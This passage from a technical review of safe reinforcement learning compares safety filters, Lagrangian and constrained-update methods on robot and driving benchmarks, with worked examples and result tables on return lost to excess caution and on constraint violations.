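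If the dynamics change, the filter can become too lax or too strict. If a wet road halves the car's braking power, stopping from 80 km/h takes 61.7 metres instead of 30.9, and the old filter would let the car hold its speed until it was too late to stop. If the car got better brakes, the old filter would still be safe, but it would make the car brake sooner than necessary.

A filter that changes during training also violates the assumption, even if every version is safe. A proposal that used to trigger the fallback may now pass unchanged, so the learner's old records of its consequences are wrong. This can increase the learning shortfall until new experience replaces those records. The convergence proof for RECREG allows the safe set to change during training, but only under strict conditions.

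Finally, the agent must keep the same filter after training. The theorem does not cover the policy without the filter, and the drone's return fell from 214 to 31 without it.

Switching to a stricter filter after training can also cause an unnecessary loss. Suppose the best policy under the old filter earns a return of 80, and the best under the new filter earns 72. If the new filter blocks a manoeuvre that the trained agent's plan depends on, the agent might earn only 50. Excess caution accounts for 8 of the 30 lost points, and the other 22 are a learning shortfall that retraining with the new filter could reduce. The late check in the branching example causes the same kind of loss.

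Agents can still earn a good return after their filter is removed. In experiments from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), some agents trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then continued without it. They still performed well because the shield had helped them find a reward that was hard to reach by chance. Phasing the shield out gradually worked even better, but only the agents that kept their shield had a guarantee against violations.

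### Tests with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their approach with Safety-Gymnasium's Car robot on two simplified tasks. The Goal task had four fixed pillars and a wall, and the Circle task had a square wall as its boundary.

Two filters used a fallback policy and a reachability value, both trained in advance over 2 million steps. The value-based filter used the reachability value to decide whether a proposed action was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action if the robot almost came to a stop.

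With each filter, the robot learned its task using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). The comparison agents were SAC without a filter, whose episodes ended at the first violation, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Every method had five random seeds and trained for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. At the end of this training, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Violations in training, Goal | Violations in training, Circle | Return, Goal | Return, Circle |
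|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | None | None | High | Highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | Fewer than either unfiltered agent | Fewer than either unfiltered agent | High | Similar to unfiltered SAC |
| SAC, no filter | Second most | Most | High | Lower than with the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | Most | Second most | Much lower | Almost none |

The higher return on Circle with the rollout-based filter must come from better learning, because the unfiltered agent could have learned to drive the same way. The filtered agent also learned faster. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed leads an unfiltered agent to drive into the wall, so the filter prevents many useless attempts. On Goal, where the direct route is often clear, filtering made less difference to the speed of learning.

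The comparison with CPO is less informative. CPO learns only from fresh experience, while SAC reuses old data, so 100,000 steps is a very short run for CPO. Ray and colleagues trained their simplest robots for 10 million steps. CPO's policy network was also smaller, with 64 units per layer instead of 256. When Oh and colleagues let CPO train until it converged, it matched the other methods on Goal and reached about the same return as unfiltered SAC on Circle.

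The violation counts also leave out the 2 million steps used to train the fallback and the reachability value, 20 times as many as the training on Goal used. Designers can reuse a filter for other tasks only if the robot's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. For the value-based filter, Oh and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and kept the ones with the highest return and fewest violations, so its results look somewhat better than a designer could expect without such a search.

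These results are good evidence that filtering doesn't always hinder learning, even with neural networks and continuous actions. They don't show whether a least-restrictive filter preserves the best safe return, because neither filter is known to be least-restrictive. The rollout-based filter may reject safe actions if its fallback is poor, and the value-based filter makes mistakes. Nobody calculated the best safe return on either task, so the return lost to excess caution could be zero or substantial. It is also unknown how much return is lost to the constraint itself, because the unfiltered SAC agent lost all future reward after a violation and so learned to avoid violations too.

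The tasks also suit filtering unusually well. The obstacles never moved, so the reachability value had to cover only one layout per task, unlike in the standard Goal task. The car could make itself safe by stopping, which a flying drone or a robot in mid-stride can't do.

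## Overcautious filters and how the allowed set can grow

A filter that is too strict at the start of training may stay too strict. If it wrongly classifies a safe action as unsafe, the agent never executes that action and so collects no evidence of the error. The loss in return from excess caution can then persist however long the agent trains.

### A shortcut that stays closed

Suppose a robot earns 1 point each time it reaches a goal, then restarts from the same place. A narrow passage gets it there in 20 steps, while a detour takes 50. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the passage is worth 50 points and the detour 20. The filter blocks any route on which more than 10% of trips so far have ended in a collision.

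Early in training the robot steers badly and hits the wall on 3 of its first 20 trips through the passage. This puts the tally at 15%, so the filter closes the passage. The robot then learns to steer on the detour, and its true risk in the passage falls to 1% per trip. The tally stays at 3 out of 20 because the robot makes no new trips through the passage. Eleven trips without a collision would bring it down to 3 out of 31, or 9.7%, and reopen the passage. The chance of a collision during those eleven trips is only about 10%, but the robot never makes them, and it loses 30 points in every episode.

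Once training has shifted the policy towards the detour, the policy rarely proposes the passage, so even a corrected filter may change nothing at first. RECREG strengthens this effect because it lowers the task value of the actions it rejects.

A learned safety critic is less rigid than a tally. It can re-evaluate old records under the current policy, so its estimate for the passage may fall as the robot's steering improves. It also generalises from similar actions. Deliberate pessimism makes the filter more rigid. Conservative Safety Critics raises the estimated danger of actions that are missing from the data, and blocked actions stay missing because they are never tried.

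### Why the opposite error corrects itself

Now suppose the passage really is dangerous, with a 20% chance of a collision on each trip, but the robot was lucky and hit the wall only once in its first 20 trips. The tally is 5%, so the passage stays open, and the robot keeps using it because it is the shorter route. Ten more trips will produce about two more collisions, which brings the tally to 3 out of 30, exactly at the threshold, so the next collision closes the passage.

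Both errors take about the same number of trips to correct, but the robot never makes those trips when the passage is wrongly closed. When the passage is wrongly open, the robot probably makes them within its next episode and collides about three times in the process.

A filter that starts with equal numbers of both errors will therefore end up with mostly overcautious ones. Some unsafe actions may also remain wrongly allowed because the task doesn't lead the policy to propose them, but these do no harm until the task changes. Violation counts don't reveal the imbalance, because they fall as the filter blocks unsafe actions and stay low even if it never unblocks the safe ones.

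To reopen a route, the agent needs evidence about actions it isn't allowed to take. It can try them at some risk, or learn about them from similar actions it is already allowed to take.

### SOOPER: exploring within reach of a fallback

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on similar actions. Its method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy, called the prior, which designers train in a simulator or on recorded data. The robot may depart from the prior as long as the prior could still take over without exceeding the cost budget.

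SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict the robot's movements and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Before each action, it adds up the cost so far in the episode, the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy, and a penalty for uncertainty along the way. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it follows the prior policy.

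Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has incurred a cost of 4. Taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy would add 3, and the surcharge is 5. The total is 12, so SOOPER rejects the action. If more data later reduce the surcharge to 2, the total falls to 9 and SOOPER allows the same action.

The task policy collects such data because it earns a bonus for visiting states and actions where the networks disagree. The bonus leads the robot to try unfamiliar actions, while the surcharge stops it before it reaches a state where the prior might be unable to keep costs down. The robot therefore explores near the limit of what it is allowed to do, which reduces the uncertainty about similar actions just beyond that limit. In the passage example, it would go in only as far as it could still back out safely, and go further on later trips.

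The task policy trains on imagined episodes inside the learned model. Each episode ends when the prior would take over, and the policy then receives a cautious estimate of the prior's remaining return. The policy therefore learns to avoid takeovers where it can do better than the prior. Takeovers became rarer during training with this rule, while an agent trained without it continued to incur high costs on a cart-pole task and a simulated race car.

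Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They assume that the prior meets the budget under every model considered plausible at the start. They also assume that the true dynamics lie within the estimated uncertainty and are smooth, with known limits on how sharply they can change.

A second theorem concerns regret, the total return lost during training compared with the best policy within the budget. After N episodes, regret is at most proportional to

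Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics. If Γ were constant, four times as many episodes would at most double the bound on total regret and so halve the average per episode. But Γ also grows with N, and the bound on the average approaches zero only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N. That is plausible for smooth motion but less so for collisions and other sudden contacts.

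The experiments covered five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior had trained on. On all five, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training, even as the allowed set grew. Its return matched or exceeded that of the other methods that kept to the budget. The costs were averaged over batches of 128 episodes, so single episodes may have exceeded the budget.

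Several ablations bear directly on excess caution:

- **Pessimism.** On the cart-pole task, a larger surcharge made the agent keep to the budget more reliably without a significant loss of return, although smaller surcharges gave higher returns.
- **Optimism.** On the same task, regret was lowest with a medium exploration bonus. With a small one the agent failed to enlarge the safe region, and with a large one it spent too much time exploring. The size of the bonus mattered less as training went on.
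- **The prior's caution.** On PointGoal2, SOOPER started from three priors with different levels of caution and initial return. All three runs reached near-optimal returns within the budget.
- **The prior's skill.** When the goal radius in PointGoal1 shrank from 0.3 to 0.15, agents that learned their task policy from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes. An agent that started from a trained policy but used simple braking as its fallback was safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

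The result with three priors is the best evidence here that an overcautious start need not be permanent.

SOOPER also learned on a real remote-controlled race car, choosing an action 60 times a second to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior came from a simulator. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. The car could touch a tyre without exceeding the limit, because the cost of a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy and a gentle touch added little. In a second experiment, the prior came from 25,000 recorded steps on the real car, roughly ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the limit.

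### Exploratory steps that fit the cost limit

An agent without a safe prior can still limit how far it explores. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) do this with COX-Q in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. Like Soft Actor-Critic, COX-Q learns from recorded experience.

COX-Q builds on optimistic exploration, which shifts the policy's average action towards actions that might earn more than expected. Five reward critics make separate estimates, and the method adds a bonus where they disagree. The agent then tries promising actions more often, including ones the average estimate undervalues. Ordinary optimistic exploration ignores cost, so it can lead the agent into danger.

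COX-Q therefore shortens the shift when a full shift would raise the predicted cost above the limit. With a limit of 10 and a current predicted cost of 8, COX-Q makes only half of a shift that would raise the predicted cost by 4. If the predicted cost is already above 10, COX-Q makes no shift that would raise it further and instead searches for a direction that lowers the cost without lowering the estimated return.

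The method also lowers the maximum shift when recent cost exceeds the limit and raises it when recent cost is below the limit. The range of exploratory actions can therefore widen as the agent becomes safer. An overestimate of cost can still suppress exploration, but the self-confirming loop is weaker than with a filter because the agent keeps sampling random variations around its policy's average action.

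All of this assumes accurate cost critics, which a new agent doesn't have. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't control cost well early in training. On five Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, the critics at first underestimated cost, and the agent exceeded the cost limit of 10 per 400-step episode in both training and testing. Training and testing costs later fell below the limit, and returns matched or exceeded those of the other methods that reuse recorded experience, with the clearest gains on CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1.

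The exploration rule contributed little to those results. Reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of cases during the first 200,000 steps, and versions with simpler or no optimistic exploration performed about equally well. The rule made more difference on speed-limit tasks. Optimistic exploration raised the cost incurred during training there, but COX-Q kept it near or below the cost limit, and its final policies had high returns and almost no cost.

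A driving experiment gives actual counts of unsafe events. A simulated car had to overtake on a highway, cross an intersection and turn at a T-junction, with 512,000 training steps and 2,000 test runs for each scenario. These totals combine the three scenarios:

| Method | Collisions and off-road events in training | Collisions and off-road events in testing | Test runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
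| Lagrangian Soft Actor-Critic | 5,290 | 288 | 2 |
| Conservative cost critic, no optimistic exploration | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| Optimistic exploration without COX-Q's cost rule | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

COX-Q had less than half as many unsafe events in training as the other optimistic method, which used the same type of critic. It also avoided the excess caution of that method, whose agent failed to finish within 60 seconds in 887 of 2,000 overtaking tests. COX-Q had 624 more unsafe events in training than the method with the conservative critic but 115 fewer in testing, although these two methods also use different critics.

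Even so, COX-Q's training included about one unsafe event every 83 seconds of simulated driving, which would be unacceptable on a real road. The evidence also comes from only one training run per method and scenario. The cost limit was only 0.01, so the car counted as over the limit throughout training, and the maximum shift stayed fixed. The experiment therefore mainly tested how COX-Q changes the direction of exploration, and provides little evidence about how the range of actions grows as the agent becomes safer.

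### A safe set that grows towards reward

Rao and colleagues combine return and safety in a single value, so that learning to earn more return also changes which states the agent can keep safe. With r as the reward, h(s) as the safety margin and disturbances left out, their unified Bellman operator is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · min{r, K · h(s)} + γ · min{r + E[max over actions a′ of Q(s′, a′)], Y(s, a)}

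The safety value Y(s, a) is the worst margin the current policy will have after action a, multiplied by a scale K. It caps the action's estimated return. If the caps are high enough, the formula reduces to the ordinary update, r + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]. If the action leads to a failure, the cap is negative. Rewards are never negative in this setting, so a safe action then has a higher estimated return.

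A low K makes the agent overcautious. Suppose one safe action has an estimated return of 50 and a worst margin of 0.2, and another has a return of 40 and a margin of 0.6. With K = 100 and γ close to 1, the caps are 20 and 60, so the agent values the actions at 20 and 40 and chooses the second, even though the first has the higher return. Raising K to 1,000 lifts the caps to 200 and 600, above both returns, so the agent chooses the first.

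The theory guarantees the best safe return if K is at least

(2 − γ) · R / ((1 − γ) · δ)

where R is the highest reward per step and δ is a lower bound on the worst margin under the safe policies in the theorem. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, K must be at least 10,100. If δ is zero, because a safe policy can run right along the boundary, no finite K carries this guarantee.

An exact calculation on a small problem shows how much K matters. A point on a line had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward drew it towards a position at 1.2. The problem had 60,379 states and nine actions, and no method violated the constraint:

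| Method | Average shortfall from the best safe value |
|---|---|
| Action mask | 0.301 |
| Projection | 0.301 |
| Least-restrictive filter | 0.452 |
| Unified operator, K = 20,000 | 0 |
| Unified operator, K = 10,000 | 0.541 |
| Unified operator, K = 1,000 | 5.615 |

The mask identified the safe actions exactly, so its shortfall came from the task values, which had been learned without the constraint, as in the late check on Q-learning. The least-restrictive filter also used task values learned without the constraint, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which concerns agents that train with their filter.

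Rao and colleagues also claim that the safe set grows toward states with higher task return. Here, the safe set contains the states from which the current policy stays safe, rather than those from which the best possible safety policy would. A policy trained to maximize reward gets most of its experience in high-reward states, so it should learn to stay safe there first.

They demonstrate this on an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart that must stay within 0.8 metres of the centre. The reward favoured movement to the right. During training, the estimated safe set first grew towards the right-hand limit and later approached the largest possible safe set. One simple task is weak evidence for a general pattern, and the convergence theorems cover the end result of learning, not the order in which the set grows.

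The method also doesn't guarantee a limit on violations as the allowed set grows. It can start without a safe policy, but it needs a well-defined safety margin. Its formal guarantee covers the learned policy, and Rao and colleagues state that safety throughout training would also require a safe start and a safe way to explore.

With neural networks, they tested the finished policies on 11 robot tasks under adversarial pushes. The average cost per episode was at most 0.03, and on ten of them the return was higher than with a least-restrictive filter. That filter was at a disadvantage because it was paired with a task policy trained without regard to safety. Very high values of K could make training unstable, so the main experiments used values from 200 to 1,200, which may have left some excess caution.

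### A constraint that switches off inside the limit

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) changes only the policy update and does not limit which actions the agent executes. Its safety-guiding policy constraint pulls the policy towards safer actions when the cost critic predicts that it is outside the safe set. The constraint is inactive once the predicted cost is within the limit, so the policy can then be optimized freely for return.

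For each state in a training batch, the method generates candidate actions by making small random changes to the policy's action. It uses 16 candidates on speed-limit tasks and 64 on navigation tasks, including the unchanged action. It selects the candidate with the lowest score, which is 0.1 times the size of the change plus any predicted cost above the limit.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the proposed action has a predicted cost of 30. Leaving the action unchanged scores 5. A change of size 0.2 that lowers the cost to 27 scores 2.02, and a change of size 0.3 that lowers it to 24 scores 0.03. The method selects the last option because it has the lowest score, and pulls the policy towards the changed action. If the original cost had been 24, leaving the action unchanged would have scored 0, and the method would not have pulled the policy. It also doesn't pull the policy if the search finds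 nothing better nearby, even when the action is unsafe.

The constraint has its own weight, which rises while the method is finding safer alternatives and never falls. If a falling Lagrangian weight lets the policy drift back over the limit, this other weight is still at full strength and pulls the policy back, so costs should swing less around the limit.

The method does not require a safe policy at the start. It relies on the cost critic, but it also compares the critic's average prediction with the average cost measured in recent episodes and subtracts the difference from every prediction. If the critic predicts 35 on average and the measured cost is 28, every prediction falls by 7. This can correct a critic that overestimates cost in general, but not a wrong estimate for one particular action. The agent still executes its own actions, so it can collect the evidence to correct such mistakes,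 but it violates the constraints when the critic was right.

Liu, Zhang and Cong tested two versions with a limit of 25, using five training seeds and 100 test episodes per seed. The table compares the version based on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) with the ordinary Lagrangian method and with constrained variational policy optimization (CVPO), which builds a cost penalty into the weights of sampled actions:

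| Task | Lagrangian SAC: return / cost | CVPO: return / cost | SAC with safety guidance: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant speed limit | 1,331 / 22.1 | 1,659 / 10.7 | 2,886 / 7.0 |
| Walker speed limit | 921 / 27.1 | 2,144 / 14.8 | 2,831 / 1.5 |
| PointGoal1 | 20.6 / 21.3 | 26.8 / 24.9 | 25.6 / 12.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 25.9 | 34.3 / 23.5 | 31.8 / 13.0 |
| PointButton1 | 32.6 / 26.9 | 32.4 / 25.1 | 29.4 / 14.4 |

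Safety guidance improved both return and cost on the speed-limit tasks. On the navigation tasks, the average run left nearly half or more of the cost budget unused, and on CarGoal1, CVPO's return was 2.5 points higher while still meeting the limit. One likely reason is that the constraint applies to individual actions, whereas the budget applies to an average. A policy with a predicted cost of 40 in a tenth of states and 20 in the rest averages 22, which is within the budget, but the method still adjusts its actions in the costly states.

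In most tasks, the guided policies were among the first whose test cost fell below the limit. Until then, nothing prevented the robots from executing unsafe actions. The published costs come from test episodes, so they don't give the total number of violations in training.

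## Measured return and violations on continuous-control benchmarks

SGPC earned 2.5 fewer points than a less cautious method on CarGoal1. Whether a gap like that is a large loss depends on which policy is the baseline.

### Two ways to calculate the loss

One standard is an agent trained without constraints:

loss = (unconstrained return − safe agent's return) / unconstrained return

This figure includes the price of the constraint. The other standard, the best safe policy, leaves that price out:

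loss = (best safe return − safe agent's return) / best safe return

The second figure is a fairer measure of a method, but researchers can rarely calculate it because the best safe return is unknown for most robot tasks. They can substitute the return of the best known policy within the budget. The true best may be higher, so this substitute may understate the loss but cannot overstate it. Only the difference in points is meaningful when returns are negative, because both fractions then give misleading values.

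OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of benchmark results from a software library for safe reinforcement learning, provides a worked case. It compares Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost, with its Lagrangian version. Both trained on PointGoal1 for 10 million steps, and the budget was 25:

| | Return | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 27.20 ± 0.44 | 45.88 ± 11.27 |
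| Lagrangian TRPO | 18.51 ± 3.83 | 22.98 ± 8.45 |

The Lagrangian version scored 8.69 points lower (32%) and had 22.9 fewer unsafe steps per episode (50%). It lost about 0.38 points for each unsafe step avoided.

The benchmark's example script uses five seeds. If the spreads are standard deviations over five seeds, the 95% intervals are about 4 to 13 points for the lost return and about 8 to 38 for the avoided unsafe steps. In the same comparison for PPO, the average cost fell from 55.7 to 25.8, but both figures have a spread of about 35, so the whole reduction could be due to chance.

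For the second kind of loss, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, provide a standard. They trained several Lagrangian agents on the unmodified benchmark tasks, and the column for the best return within the budget comes from those agents:

| Task | TRPO: return / cost | Lagrangian TRPO: return / cost | Best return within the budget | Loss against TRPO | Loss against the best within the budget |
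|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.2 / 46 | 18.5 / 23 | 27.4 | 32% | 32% |
| CarGoal1 | 36.6 / 56 | 27.0 / 27 | 36.8 | 26% | 27% |
| PointGoal2 | 25.6 / 202 | 4.6 / 26 | 15.9 | 82% | 71% |
| Ant speed limit | 6,027 / 933 | 3,042 / 20 | 3,328 | 50% | 9% |

On the two easier Goal tasks, an agent within the budget earned slightly more return than unconstrained TRPO, so Lagrangian TRPO's entire loss of return was avoidable. An unconstrained agent trained equally well might earn even more, so the constraint may still reduce return in a way these figures don't show. On the Ant task, the constraint itself accounts for most of the loss.

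### How much the Lagrangian weight can achieve

Lagrangian methods discard no actions, so their results indicate what an agent can achieve with penalties alone. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) mapped the trade-off between return and cost on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four about navigation and four about speed limits. They trained PPO with 25 fixed penalty weights between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds and 35 million steps per run. For each weight, they plotted average return against average cost over the last 5% of training.

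The points trace a Pareto frontier, along which an agent can't gain return without more cost. Where the frontier is steep, a slightly stricter limit loses a lot of return. These are the results of the fixed weights that they selected for two cost limits:

| Task | Limit 10: return / cost | Limit 25: return / cost |
|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 45.2 / 4.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 23.8 / 25.5 |
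| PointButton1 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 3.8 / 14.1 |
| PointPush1 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 5.0 / 28.1 |

On PointGoal1, avoiding 17 more unsafe steps reduced return by 18 points, or just over one point per step. That is nearly three times the rate in the comparison of TRPO with its Lagrangian version, where TRPO took many more unsafe steps to begin with.

Spoor and colleagues also compared two ways of adjusting the weight automatically and found that neither was consistently better. On PointGoal1, with a cost limit of 10, the usual update rule reached a return of 6.6 and a cost of 9.1. A PID controller reached a return of 22.3, but its cost was 27.5.

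The frontiers show the trade-off that PPO with a penalty achieves, not the best trade-off the tasks allow. On PointGoal1, an agent trained by Moghimi and Ávila Pires reached a return of 24.4 at a cost of 7.3, about four times PPO's return at a similar cost. Some of the gap may be due to measurement, since the PPO figures come from training, when the policy still acts partly at random. But the gap is so large that the algorithm probably accounts for most of the frontiers' steepness.

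*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) had already improved the trade-off between return and cost by making the controller respond to the current excess cost as well as the accumulated excess. It achieved high returns at fairly low costs, a combination the ordinary Lagrangian method had not reached.

Sometimes the cost limit has hardly any effect. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained a Lagrangian version of PPO on a racing task with limits of 15, 25 and 35. The return stayed at about 63.8, and the cost stayed between 40.7 and 46.5, above all three limits. The experiment used one seed per limit, so it only suggests that an agent may not keep to its stated limit.

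### Penalising only the excess

The agents of Moghimi and Ávila Pires include a new one, called utility-constrained policies (UCP). An ordinary budget b limits the average cost, whereas UCP limits the average excess:

average of max(0, episode cost − b) ≤ 0

Suppose the budget is 25 and two episodes have costs of 0 and 50. Their average cost is 25, which satisfies an ordinary budget. But their average excess over the budget is 12.5, which violates the new rule because the first episode's unused budget can't offset the second's excess.

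UCP enforces this rule with a Lagrangian weight and discards no actions. The policy receives the remaining budget as an input, so it can become more careful as the budget runs out. During training, the starting budget varies at random between 0 and 30. Afterwards, a designer can change the budget without retraining the agent, which gives an unusually clean measurement of what a stricter limit costs:

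| Task | Budget 0: return / cost | Budget 5: return / cost | Budget 15: return / cost | Budget 25: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 50.8 / 0.2 | 51.0 / 2.3 | 51.2 / 7.2 | 51.4 / 14.6 |
| PointGoal1 | 20.6 / 1.9 | 22.7 / 2.4 | 24.4 / 7.3 | 25.4 / 12.0 |
| CarGoal1 | 26.2 / 1.5 | 30.1 / 2.2 | 32.2 / 6.4 | 33.3 / 11.0 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.0 / 2.8 | 3.9 / 4.4 | 7.6 / 7.5 | 10.2 / 15.4 |
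| CarButton1 | 0.1 / 2.7 | 3.3 / 3.1 | 5.3 / 6.7 | 6.4 / 15.4 |
| Ant speed limit | 3,290 / 0.9 | 3,285 / 5.7 | 3,239 / 15.7 | 3,089 / 24.8 |

Reducing the budget from 25 to 0 cut the return by 1% on PointCircle1, by about 20% on the two easier Goal tasks, and by at least 90% on PointGoal2 and CarButton1. On the Ant task, it raised the return by 6.5%. With a larger budget, the robot tended to use it early by running too fast and then slowed down. Moghimi and Ávila Pires suspect that this change in speed made its movement less stable.

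They also compared UCP with simpler versions of itself on CarGoal1, with a budget of 25:

| Agent | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lagrangian version | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| UCP trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

Limiting the excess reduced the return by 9% and removed about two thirds of the overruns. Training for a single budget removed nearly all of them but reduced the return by 18%. The ordinary version had the highest return of the three, far above the library's Lagrangian PPO, which had a return of 14.8 on this task. UCP's lead over older methods is therefore largely due to better critics and other standard techniques, as its authors acknowledge, rather than to the new constraint.

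A small change to how the Lagrangian weight is updated made the agent much less cautious. The excess is never negative, so a weight that responds only to the excess can rise but never fall. With a budget of 0, the agent trained this way had a return of 13.3 and a cost of 0.8 on CarGoal1. Tolerating an average excess of 0.0001 allowed the weight to fall again, and the agent's return rose to 28.4 and its cost to 1.8.

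### AutoSafe: blending in a safe action

Abrupt switching between a learned action and a safe one can disturb learning. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, instead blend the two in a method called AutoSafe:

executed action = (1 − w) · learned action + w · safe action

The weight w depends on the remaining safety margin m, which runs from 1 well inside the safe region to 0 at its boundary:

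w = (exp(p · (1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

The agent learns p along with its policy. When half the margin remains, the safe action gets a weight of 38% with p = 1 but only 8% with p = 5, so a larger p leaves the learned policy in control for longer. The blend also reduces random exploration near the boundary, because it multiplies the spread of the learned actions by 1 − w, where w is the safe action's weight. AutoSafe fully discards the learned action only at the boundary itself, where the safe action replaces it.

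The safe action comes from a controller that designers derive from a model of the robot. In the experiments, a replacement filter called SimplexRL was built on the same kind of controller, while a projection filter used a control barrier function. Among the other methods, AdaLam also blends in a safe policy but doesn't enforce safety, and Residual adds a learned correction to a safe controller. The Lyapunov method adds a penalty based on a measure of stability. Each cell gives the average return and number of violations over five seeds:

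| Method | Cartpole | Glucose control | Quadrotor | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic, no constraint | 478.6 / 74.4 | −155.0 / 24.4 | 0.6 / 2,437 | 602 / 1,896 |
| SimplexRL (replacement) | 384.5 / 0 | −124.0 / 0 | 17.5 / 50 | 1,881 / 0.2 |
| Projection | 448.2 / 43.8 | −143.4 / 13.4 | 132.4 / 877 | 13 / 17,502 |
| AdaLam | 473.7 / 39.8 | −384.1 / 0 | 88.8 / 47,150 | 477 / 961 |
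| Residual | 477.6 / 16.4 | −503.3 / 47.8 | 0.4 / 1,259 | 1,494 / 523 |
| Lyapunov penalty | 475.2 / 19.0 | −195.6 / 20.2 | 0.1 / 8,391 | 409 / 2,082 |
| Lagrangian | 474.9 / 99.2 | −192.6 / 23.6 | 0.0 / 262,756 | 18 / 17,825 |
| AutoSafe | 477.7 / 0 | −131.2 / 0 | 740.8 / 0 | 2,015 / 0 |

On Cartpole, replacement lost 20% of the unconstrained return. AutoSafe lost almost nothing and also had no violations, so the constraint can't explain the 20% loss. The spread of 128 for SimplexRL suggests that some of its runs did very badly while others did well.

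Cao and colleagues conclude that abrupt filters do much worse on the two more complex robots. The quadrotor results support this, but on the quadruped the replacement filter, SimplexRL, earned 93% of AutoSafe's return with almost no violations. The difference of 135 points is much smaller than the spread in either method's returns. The projection filter failed to keep the quadruped safe at all, so its low return is weak evidence about projection in general.

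AutoSafe started with a working safe controller, while the Lagrangian agent had to learn what was unsafe by violating constraints. AutoSafe's large advantage on the quadrotor therefore reflects both blending and that controller. SimplexRL is the better comparison because it also had a safe controller.

A further Cartpole experiment tested when replacement hurts. The safe controller always pushed the cart towards the centre, while the task's target was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the centre. With the two more distant targets, the replacement filter's intervention rate stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, the critic's errors grew, and the policy stopped improving. AutoSafe kept learning in all three cases. A fallback therefore does the most harm when it pulls the robot away from the task's target.

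### Cone-constrained updates

In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) instead changed the direction of the policy update. Their method, Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO), calculates which policy change would raise return fastest and which would lower predicted risk fastest. If the two changes conflict, it removes the part of each that opposes the other, then combines what is left.

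Suppose the policy has two parameters. The direction for return is (1, 0) and the direction for safety is (−0.6, 0.8), so following either one alone would make the other goal worse. Removing the part of each direction that opposes the other leaves (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8). Their average, (0.32, 0.64), improves both return and safety. Hao and colleagues prove that every such update raises return and lowers risk if the gradients are exact and the step is small enough. When the two directions are almost opposite, the method follows only the one for safety.

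They tested CCPO on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds. The table gives the return and the share of episodes with a violation over the last 10% of training, along with three of the seven comparison methods. Feasible region iteration (FRI) learns which states the agent can keep safe:

| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 23.7 / 4.9% | 28.6 / 0.5% | 25.1 / 0.3% | 13.9 / 4.5% |
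| Lagrangian PPO | 19.3 / 46.5% | 25.8 / 48.5% | 21.9 / 3.3% | 3.3 / 17.6% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 22.4 / 50.2% | 12.7 / 46.9% | 25.7 / 4.8% | 17.7 / 26.1% |
| FRI | 18.1 / 4.8% | 30.7 / 6.6% | 10.1 / 8.3% | 25.9 / 83.6% |

CCPO had fewer violations than Lagrangian PPO and a higher return on all four tasks. The safety comparison is a little harsh on Lagrangian PPO, because a method that holds its average cost at a limit will often exceed that limit in about half of its episodes. This may fully explain the violation rates near 50%. On RacecarGoal, CCPO's caution did reduce its return, which was 22% lower than that of Constrained Policy Optimization.

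Hao and colleagues also measure performance against the best safe policy, which is rarely done. In their emergency-braking task, a car approaches an obstacle and should stop in time without braking harder than necessary. The motion is simple enough that the best plan can be calculated from each starting state. CCPO and Constrained Policy Optimization both stopped safely from all 15 tested states. CCPO's driving penalty was on average 1.05% above the optimum, compared with 39.44% for Constrained Policy Optimization. Lagrangian PPO and two other methods failed to stop in time from at least one state. This is good evidence that a safe learner can come close to the best safe return, although the task has only two state variables.

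### Why results from different papers don't line up

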